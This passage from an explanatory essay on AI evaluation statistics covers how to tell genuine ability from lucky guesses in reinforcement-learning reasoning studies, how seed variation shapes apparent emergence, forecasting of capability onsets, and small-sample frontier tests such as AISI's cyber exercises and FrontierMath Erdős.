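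These results suggest that most right answers are valid when the success rate is a few per cent, but they are weak evidence about much lower rates. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck on 0.1% of its failed attempts. If it also solves the problem properly on 5% of attempts, 98% of its right answers are valid, but if it does so on only 0.01%, 9% are. The lowest group in the table also contains only five problems.

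### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Since 2025, the same question has been central to a dispute about how AI companies train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples many solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

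Researchers compared trained models with the base models they were trained from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually went ahead with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad questions. The test columns cover 821 other Omni-MATH problems and MATH500, a selection of problems from MATH.

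| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH but lowered the score at 256 attempts by five points. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, though not all of their results fit this. They compared six training algorithms, and at 256 attempts three of the trained models slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems and all six beat it on MATH500.

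Luck might explain the base models' lead. Training makes a model's answers less varied, and a model that tries hundreds of different numbers will hit the right one by accident more often than a model that keeps repeating the same ten. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues made 1,024 attempts per problem for their AIME curves, and with that many attempts the program that picks numbers at random would also solve about 19 problems.

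They anticipated this objection and made several checks. The most convincing one used programming problems, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible. The base model overtakes the trained one there too. Among 51 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model never solved.

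They also read solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model got right on less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had valid solutions to 5 of 6, not counting one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6. With so few problems, the exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 6 runs from 36% to over 99%.

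Before the AIME check, the researchers removed problems that looked guessable. They had the base model answer without any reasoning, and dropped each problem it got right at least once but less than about 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the base model still overtook the trained one. The filter is sensible, but how much it removes depends on how many answers the researchers sample, because with enough samples the model will guess the answer to almost every AIME problem at least once.

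#### Counting only valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. Their CoT-Pass@K uses the ordinary pass@k formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Their 32-billion-parameter base model also caught up with the trained one by ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead by the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it had none on Minerva.

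Their examples show that a right answer can come from bad work. In a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, the correct counts for two, three and four blue corners are 28, 56 and 22. The base model gave 20, 40 and 46, which also add up to 106, so its final answer was right. In a problem about a tetrahedron, it set up faulty formulas and never worked them out, but still gave the correct answer, 104. With over a thousand attempts per problem, such accidents are not surprising. But the 2024 problems and their answers may also have been in the model's training data, in which case it was reproducing memorised answers.

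The weak point of this measure is the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues used it because reading so many solutions by hand was impractical. They ran it three times on each solution and checked some difficult cases themselves. Suppose a base model has ten flawed solutions with the right answer, and the judge wrongly approves 10% of such solutions in a single run. The chance that it approves at least one of the ten is 65%. Requiring approval in all three runs would cut this to 1% if the judge's errors were independent, but a judge that misses a mistake once may well miss it again. The judge could also wrongly reject a base model's short but sound solutions, because its instructions treat missing steps as errors.

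Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer should improve the reasoning. Let α be the probability that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, β the probability that flawed reasoning does, and c the share of solutions with valid reasoning. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. On average, valid solutions receive (1 − c)(α − β) more than this, and flawed ones receive c(α − β) less. Training favours solutions with above-average rewards, so it favours valid reasoning whenever α is greater than β. But a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer still gets the full reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

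#### Counting only reliable success

Dragoi and colleagues propose ignoring rare successes altogether. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of items on which the model's success rate is at least τ. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning? (2024)* had already introduced a similar measure, G-Pass@k, which requires a minimum share of the k attempts to succeed. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

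pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ.

With one attempt, every threshold has the same weight, but with 256 attempts, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, where luck matters most.

The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model and two versions of it, one trained with the GRPO algorithm and the other with KL-Cov. The results are averages over five kinds of mathematics problem that differ from the training problems.

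| Model | Average success rate | Items solved at least 20% of the time | Items solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Both trained models are clearly more reliable, and Yue and colleagues also found that training raises the success rate on a single attempt. The disagreement is about rare successes, and a threshold of 20% can't resolve it. The measure gives a zero for any item solved on fewer than 20% of attempts, so a model that works out a valid solution on 1% of attempts scores the same as a model with no ability. The threshold doesn't fully exclude luck either. If one number is the answer to a tenth of the items, a model that always gives that number scores 10% at every threshold.

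*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary (2026)* treats a fall in pass@256 as a real loss of ability to solve some problems, and counts a training method as unsuccessful if it improves single attempts but lowers pass@256. The programming results make it hard to dismiss the base models' lead as luck. But on mathematics tests with short numerical answers, nobody has yet shown how much of the lead would remain after a large, careful check of the reasoning.

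### How to tell ability from luck

A researcher can estimate part of the guessing rate without new sampling by checking how often a model's answers to each item match the correct answers to other items of the same kind. If 0.1% match, the model should get about 10 lucky successes in 10,000 attempts at an item. Luck alone would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so 20 successes on one item chosen in advance would be good evidence of more than luck. But on a test of 300 items, at least one item would probably reach 20 by luck. This method also misses guesses that use clues in the question, such as a nearby date. Asking for an answer without reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did, catches some of these guesses.

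Pure chance is unlikely to explain success that rises steadily with model size, because it would affect all sizes about equally, as it did for the common-word film titles. But larger models also guess better, because they learn the answer format and the likely range of answers before they learn to solve the problem. Researchers therefore need to measure the guessing rate separately for each size.

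Reading a random sample of accepted solutions to see how many are valid makes it possible to correct the success rate for both guessing and checker errors. If the checker accepts 0.1% of a model's answers and a quarter of those are valid, the model properly solves the problem on 0.025% of attempts. The sample has to come from the items with the lowest success rates, because the valid share is likely to be smallest there.

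Valid reasoning may still be memorized from a published solution, and only problems the model has not seen can rule that out. Wen and colleagues therefore put most weight on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's lead in valid solutions was larger there than on the 2024 problems. For arithmetic and other problems that a program can generate, it is easy to check for memorization by changing the numbers and sampling again. A model that can solve the problem should succeed about as often as before, while one that remembered the answer should drop to its guessing rate.

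## Sudden onsets that remain under finer measurement

With enough items and attempts, researchers can measure one model's success rate precisely. But a scaling curve usually has only one model at each size. A second model of the same size can score very differently if its training starts from another seed, which sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Whether a curve jumps between two sizes can therefore depend on the seeds used.

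Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this by training small language models on simple tasks hundreds of times. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained each model size with 200 random seeds, varying the number of layers from 1 to 12 and, separately, the width of the layers. They tested each model on 64,000 sums, scored by exact match. A model that got none right would almost certainly have a success rate below 0.005%, so the test could detect even very low success rates.

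At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, one seed produced a scaling curve with a sharp jump and another produced an almost straight line.

### Training runs as a third sample size

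With only one training run per model size, a gradual change can look like a jump. Suppose a run that learns the task scores 90% and a run that fails scores 0%.

| Relative model size | Share of runs that learn the task | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 45% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 75% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 95% | 85.5% |

A researcher who trains one model at each size gets a series of scores that are each either 0% or 90%. In 70% of these series, all the zeros come before the high scores, so the curve jumps once, from 0% to 90%. The jump comes between sizes 2 and 4 in 24% of series and between sizes 4 and 8 in 30%. In 29% of series, a larger model scores 0% after a smaller one has scored 90%.

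The number of training runs is thus a third sample size, besides the numbers of items and attempts. With 1,000 items, the standard error of a successful run's score is about one point, but successful and failed runs differ by 90 points, so adding items hardly helps. At size 4, increasing the number of runs from ten to 200 reduces the standard error of the average score from 14 points to 3.

The exact bound for tests with no successes also applies to training runs. If no run learns a task, the 95% upper bound on the share that would learn it is 26% after ten runs, 63% after three and 95% after one. A single failed run is therefore very weak evidence that models of its size can't learn the task.

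The difference between runs is real, even when averaging over seeds hides it. In the example, no model of size 4 scores the average of 40.5%. If a company trains only one large model, its users will find that the model either can do the task or can't.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether strict scoring had created the two groups. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged these losses over the test. The addition runs still formed two groups. This measure also limits how often sampling could produce a correct answer, because a whole answer can't be more probable than its least probable token. If the loss on that token is 5, the model produces the answer on less than 0.7% of attempts. Repeated sampling might find such rare successes, but the runs would still form two groups.

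Some changes were abrupt even across seeds. At the smallest size, none of the addition runs worked on the longer numbers. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly when models reached three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that gather information from earlier tokens) per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a curve with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

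Differences between random seeds may also explain some scores that fall before they rise, which Wei had used as an argument against the measurement explanation. In the counting task, the average score first fell and then rose as the models became wider. Scores in the successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths.

#### Evidence from language tasks

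Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above. The low group scored far below guessing because it had not learned to reply with a valid option. The loss on the answers also formed separate clusters.

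All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher with the same mixture. But that model went through the training data five times and the smaller one twice, so size was not the only difference. The experiment is also weak evidence about how much full training runs vary, because all runs of a given size shared most of their starting weights.

In a third task, which tested grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, moving the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong one, moving the first auxiliary verb. The test contained sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the rules give different questions. With 80 seeds per setting, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Models with six layers varied more between runs. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the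 wrong rule.

In this task, the average over seeds sometimes jumped too. It rose from near 0% to about 80% when the researchers raised the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule from 0 to 10%. More seeds would measure that average more precisely but would not remove the jump. Testing proportions between 0 and 10% might show a more gradual rise.

### Attention patterns and jumps during training

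In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside the model. They used Pythia models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten training runs per size and 154 saved checkpoints per run. In their main task, the prompt contains a string of tokens and then repeats it without the last token, which the model has to supply. They counted the ability as present once the correct token was the model's most probable next token.

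Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. This suggests how an ability can appear suddenly as model size increases. If models of one size typically need 200,000 training steps to learn a task and training stops at 143,000, as it does for Pythia, most runs at that size will fail, while most runs of a larger model that typically needs 50,000 steps will succeed.

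Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of the run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of training.

The researchers read the probability directly from the model, which gives the success rate that unlimited sampling would find, so more attempts could not have smoothed this jump. Adding items could have smoothed the average score, because items in the same task jumped at different steps, but each item would still jump. The "very small" probability may also have been rising earlier by amounts that an ordinary plot would hide.

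#### How the heads work together

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens in the prompt so far and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. Suppose the string contains an 8 followed by a 9, and the prompt ends with the second 8. One head makes each token attend to the token just before it, so the position of the 9 includes the information that an 8 came before it. At the end of the prompt, another head attends to the position that follows the earlier 8 and copies the 9.

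The model needs both heads to solve the task, and either pattern alone helps little. This may be why the probability rises so suddenly. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues illustrate, both heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump and had clear patterns after it.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, they compared the first checkpoint that solved an item with the one just before it:

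1. Run the same prompt through both checkpoints.
2. In the earlier checkpoint, replace one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later one, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct token rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, and then replace the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together.

This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already carry out the rest of the computation but did not attend to the right tokens. The evidence is causal, but it is weakened because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same item, and because the transferred patterns mark the tokens that matter in that prompt and so supply part of the solution.

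Baherwani and colleagues found stronger evidence by training models from scratch. In their artificial task, each output bit was the parity of a few of 16 input bits. With three relevant bits per output, the loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. The flat periods disappeared when the researchers biased the model's attention towards the relevant bits from the start of training. With eight relevant bits, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the bias converged in under 1,000.

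The same group found sudden changes and influential attention patterns in three other Pythia tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered pattern, and working out which of two named people receives something. These are elementary abilities in models with under a billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains the rises in multi-digit arithmetic or MMLU.

### What a trend below the onset can predict

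The argument that sudden onsets come from measurement often combines three separate claims: that the success rate is above zero before the onset, that it rises smoothly, and that its rise is predictable. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Almost any language model has a success rate above zero because it gives every possible token some probability. Even an untrained model will very occasionally produce the right answer if it samples without restrictions and is allowed enough tokens to write it. The rate is informative only if it exceeds what guessing would give. Even then, improvement may not follow, as with GPT-3's rare successes at reversing words.

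A smooth rise doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In the tasks with accelerated emergence, success rates rose smoothly, but a trend fitted to the smallest models would have underestimated the larger ones. Variation between runs also limits forecasts. In the made-up example, a forecaster who knows exactly what share of runs succeed can predict the average score at size 4, but can say only that the next run has a 45% chance of learning the task.

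To support the claim of predictability, researchers have to forecast a result they did not use in the fit, and report how far ahead they forecast and how large the error was.

#### Forecasts by finetuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast onsets from models that still scored near chance. They finetuned the models by training them further on examples of the task. The finetuned models showed the ability at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in development, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. More finetuning data moved the onset even earlier.

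They described the score by

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before the onset, and A is the slope after it. E is the loss at which the onset occurs. They let E depend on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C.

They fitted the constants to models finetuned on different amounts of data, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the onset without finetuning.

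They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted onset was within 0.1 nats of the true one. A nat is a unit of loss, and a fall of 0.1 nats makes the correct next token about 10% more probable on average.

The table shows how far ahead of the onset the method worked by comparing the training compute of the most heavily trained model in the fit with that of the first model past the onset.

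| Test | Longest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Fits that used only earlier checkpoints missed by more than 0.1 nats. On GSM8K, one forecast also narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is wide compared with these distances. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that enlarging LLaMA 2, a Meta model, from 70 to 325 billion parameters would lower its loss by 0.15 nats. At that scale, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold increase in size. It probably corresponds to a smaller factor for the models in the four tests, where loss falls faster with size.

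The method assumes a flat score before the onset, so it can work without measuring a rising success rate there. Its success is evidence that some onsets are predictable, but not that rare successes predict them. Snell and colleagues still saw an onset on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. Du and colleagues had similarly found a tipping point under continuous scoring.

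The 325-billion figure was a forecast of the onset on APPS, a difficult programming test. The LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion model solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues treated all three as being before the onset and gave a likely range of 250 to 500 billion parameters. No larger LLaMA 2 model exists to check the forecast. If the test used all 5,000 problems, the models solved 2, 2 and 8 of them, too few to establish a trend. Repeated sampling could have shown whether there was a trend.

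#### Forecasts along a training run

Patel and colleagues forecast over a longer distance, but within a single training run. Their 18-fold forecast from expert solutions had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, but the errors differed greatly between tests. The table shows the two tests with the smallest errors for their method and the two with the largest.

| Test | Error from expert solutions | Error from loss | Error from compute |
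|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 points | 3.6 points | 5.8 points |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 points | 9.4 points | 10.5 points |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 points | 0.1 points | 3.6 points |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 points | 8.6 points | 0.0 points |

Their method had the smallest error on five of the ten tests. Each error comes from one final checkpoint, so an error near zero may be partly luck. On harder reasoning tests, they forecast only their own measures, not accuracy, with an average error of 3% of each measure's range over a fourfold increase in compute. A measure of agreement with an expert can't show when a model will start to solve the problems itself, even if the measure is smooth and predictable.

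In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a training run's accuracy curve from the first 20%. Over 66 tests, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve fitted to loss, even though the S-shaped curve was given the true future loss. Scores on some of these tests hardly change, which makes small errors easier to achieve. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network and 3.6 for the S-shaped curve. The S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large for model families that were not in the training data as for familiar models with a new seed.

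#### How often the trends hold

These forecasts cover tests that the forecasters chose, so they don't show how often forecasting works in general. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study. On 18 (39%), accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On each of the other 28, accuracy fell as models improved, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

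Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of existing curves and made no forecasts, so their result has no extrapolation distance or error. Patel and colleagues nonetheless cite it as evidence that most such fits fail to extrapolate. The classification also does not separate irregular changes in ability from the effects of too few items or a guessing floor, which could explain some of the noisy and flat curves.

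Small changes in method also altered the curves, so a trend found in one study may not hold in another, even on the same test. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across models with similar losses but a clearer one across models with a wider range of losses.

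Predictions are more stable for the best score that models can reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that 98% of finished models stay below at a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, the share of models below that limit in the next period stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On competition mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the limit. The study compared periods only at amounts of compute that both covered, so it tested forecasts for later models but not for larger ones.

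Poor tuning of small models is another reason trends fail. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a trend to the loss of models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. For each model size, they tried different combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a reliable trend. With 64, the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256, the fit was accurate.

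At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings finds none of the good ones 72% of the time with the smaller model and 27% of the time with the larger. The smaller model will therefore often look worse than it would with good settings, which can exaggerate the improvement with size.

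Tuning improves forecasts of the loss, but forecasting an ability also requires knowing the loss at which it appears. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses are equal. They add that researchers often can't know in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss, and that better metrics reduce the irregularities on individual tests but don't remove them.

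## Frontier tests with few tasks and few attempts

Testers can afford thousands of attempts when a small model answers school mathematics problems and a program checks the answers. Tests of the strongest models now include tasks that would take a person days, and a single attempt can run for hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Testers therefore have few tasks and make few attempts at each, so zeros and small counts are again common.

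### Ten runs of one exercise

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, finished none of its 10 attempts. It completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

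Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0 of 10, and its interval of 0 to 31% overlaps widely with the first. If the models were equally good and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would have all three successes in 120 of 1,140 possible arrangements, or 10.5%, and Opus 4.6 would have all three equally often. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.21, which is weak evidence of a difference. Mythos Preview would have needed five successes in its ten attempts to bring the p-value below 0.05. Twenty attempts per model at the same success rates would have given a p-value of 0.02.

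Results from other models strengthen the case. Six earlier models, including Opus 4.6, made 40 attempts in total with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none finished. Comparing Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 with their 0 out of 40 gives a p-value of 0.006. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier models as a group, but most of them were weaker than Opus 4.6, so it doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6.

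In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts (exact interval 26% to 88%). The p-value for the difference between that and 3 out of 10 is 0.37. The later version also finished a second exercise that no model had completed before, which is better evidence of improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, though Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported 2 out of 10. A difference of one success in ten attempts is almost no evidence about which of two models is better.

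A long exercise can also make steady progress look sudden. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently 90% of the time, a model would finish 3.4% of its attempts, and ten attempts would all fail about 70% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 96.3% would raise the finishing rate to 30%, or an expected three successes in ten attempts. A rate of 98.4% per step would raise it to 60%.

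The same institute has a larger set of shorter tasks, but only six of them take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A perfect score, like a score of zero, only puts a bound on a model's ability. If the six were a random sample of such tasks, six out of six would still be compatible with a model that can reliably solve only 61% of them. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to estimate how long a task has to be before the models start to fail.

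A few attempts are enough to show a very large difference between models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), two OpenAI models solved a harder exercise in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The exact confidence interval for 12 out of 12 starts at 74%. Even two failures in two attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would be good evidence that it is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two models were equally good, both failures among the 14 attempts would be GPT-5.6 Sol's only once in 91 times. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, so these success rates are for an easier exercise than planned.

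Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the testers had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the exercise. They spent five months building it, while a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, another hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. New exercises are much harder to produce, but they are the only way to find out whether a model would do as well on a different network.

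### A fixed budget for open problems

Mathematical tests can have more items, though attempts are still expensive. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures from a list of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, so a lucky guess would not pass.

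A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. For 2 out of 68, the exact 95% interval for the average success rate is 0.4% to 10.2%. For 0 out of 68, the upper bound is about 4%. Comparing the two results gives a p-value of 0.50, so the benchmark scores alone can't show that GPT-6 Astra is better than any one of the others.

The researchers then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets and different agent settings. It solved five problems at least once.

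| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% comes from two problems that it solves reliably. Its 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions. If it had a 3% chance on every problem, those attempts would have produced about five solutions on average, with only a 0.5% chance of producing none.

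This also strengthens the comparison with the other models. Outside the benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all five attempts and problem 126 in all three, always for less than $300. Suppose another model failed its one attempt at each problem but was equally good at both. One of the two models' six attempts at problem 74 failed, and the probability that it would be the other model's is 1/6. For problem 126, the probability is 1/4, so the probability of both is about 4%. The eight extra attempts therefore give more evidence of a difference than the whole benchmark run, although the changes in agent settings make the comparison less exact.

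The rise from two solved problems to five may have come more from larger budgets than from more attempts, since every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the extra attempts are not a benchmark score, because they did not follow a fixed protocol.

The budget rule kept GPT-6 Astra's score at 3% instead of 4%. The model also solved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but the software had charged its tokens at an older model's lower prices and so let it exceed the budget. At the actual prices, the solution cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it.

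All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, but most of the unsolved problems had two to five attempts each. Three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Showing that a model's success rate on one problem is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures, or $900,000 at $300 per attempt. At that price, reaching Hu and colleagues' cap of 100,000 attempts per item would cost $30 million for each problem.

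Cheaper repeat runs are still useful, because a model can get the same score twice by solving different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers an earlier set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, but only four of them both times. One run used the web app and the other used Epoch's own software, so the differences may not all be due to chance.

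A test made of open problems also shrinks as people and models solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists solutions from any source for 17 of the 68 conjectures as of 29 October 2026. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch compares models only on the problems that were still open at their training cutoff. With all 17 removed, a score of zero would be compatible with an average success rate of up to 5.7%. The remaining problems are also probably harder, so a zero on them would be weaker evidence about performance on the original set.

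The Lean requirement can itself produce zeros. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a result that Lean's library lacked. A model that finds a correct argument but reaches its spending limit while formalising it scores zero, the same as a model that finds no argument at all.

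### Credit for completed steps

Giving credit for each completed step can distinguish such models. On the 32-step exercise, Opus 4.6 got halfway on average, even though it scored 0 out of 10.

Step counts add less to the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than the six-step gap suggests. Mythos Preview's three completed runs contributed 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, close to the 16 for Opus 4.6. This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos Preview because it drops the best runs of only one model. With three runs at 32 steps and the rest averaging 18, the standard deviation between Mythos Preview's runs must be at least about seven steps. If Opus 4.6's runs varied as much, a six-step gap would have a p-value of about 0.07. That is stronger evidence than the p-value of 0.21 from counting completed runs, but still not conclusive.

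Models that complete the same average number of steps can also finish at different rates. A model that always stops halfway averages 16 steps and never finishes, while one that fails at the first step in half its runs and completes the rest also averages 16 but finishes 50% of the time. If all steps were equally hard and a failure ended the run, an average of 16 would imply a success rate of 95.3% per step and a finishing rate of 22%. A model would then fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. Opus 4.6 failed all ten, which is weak evidence that some later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

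A low step count can also mislead about the ability a test is meant to measure. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second exercise, which concerns industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before those systems, so AISI cautions that the failure doesn't necessarily show weakness on the industrial part.

#### When the last step is the hard one

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) examines the performance of many models on individual reasoning steps. The benchmark has 50 five-step questions about dates and 50 questions about zodiac signs with up to seven steps. A typical date question names a Korean holiday, describes a birthday relative to it, and asks for a nearby date in the lunar calendar. OpenAI's o1 scored 45% overall and GPT-4o 30%, while EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters,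 scored 1%.

The researchers report scores near zero for models trained with fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a sharp rise beyond that, but the exact threshold is doubtful. They place the rise between EXAONE 3.5 and the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. By their formula of six operations per parameter per token, the Qwen model would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported 18 trillion, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

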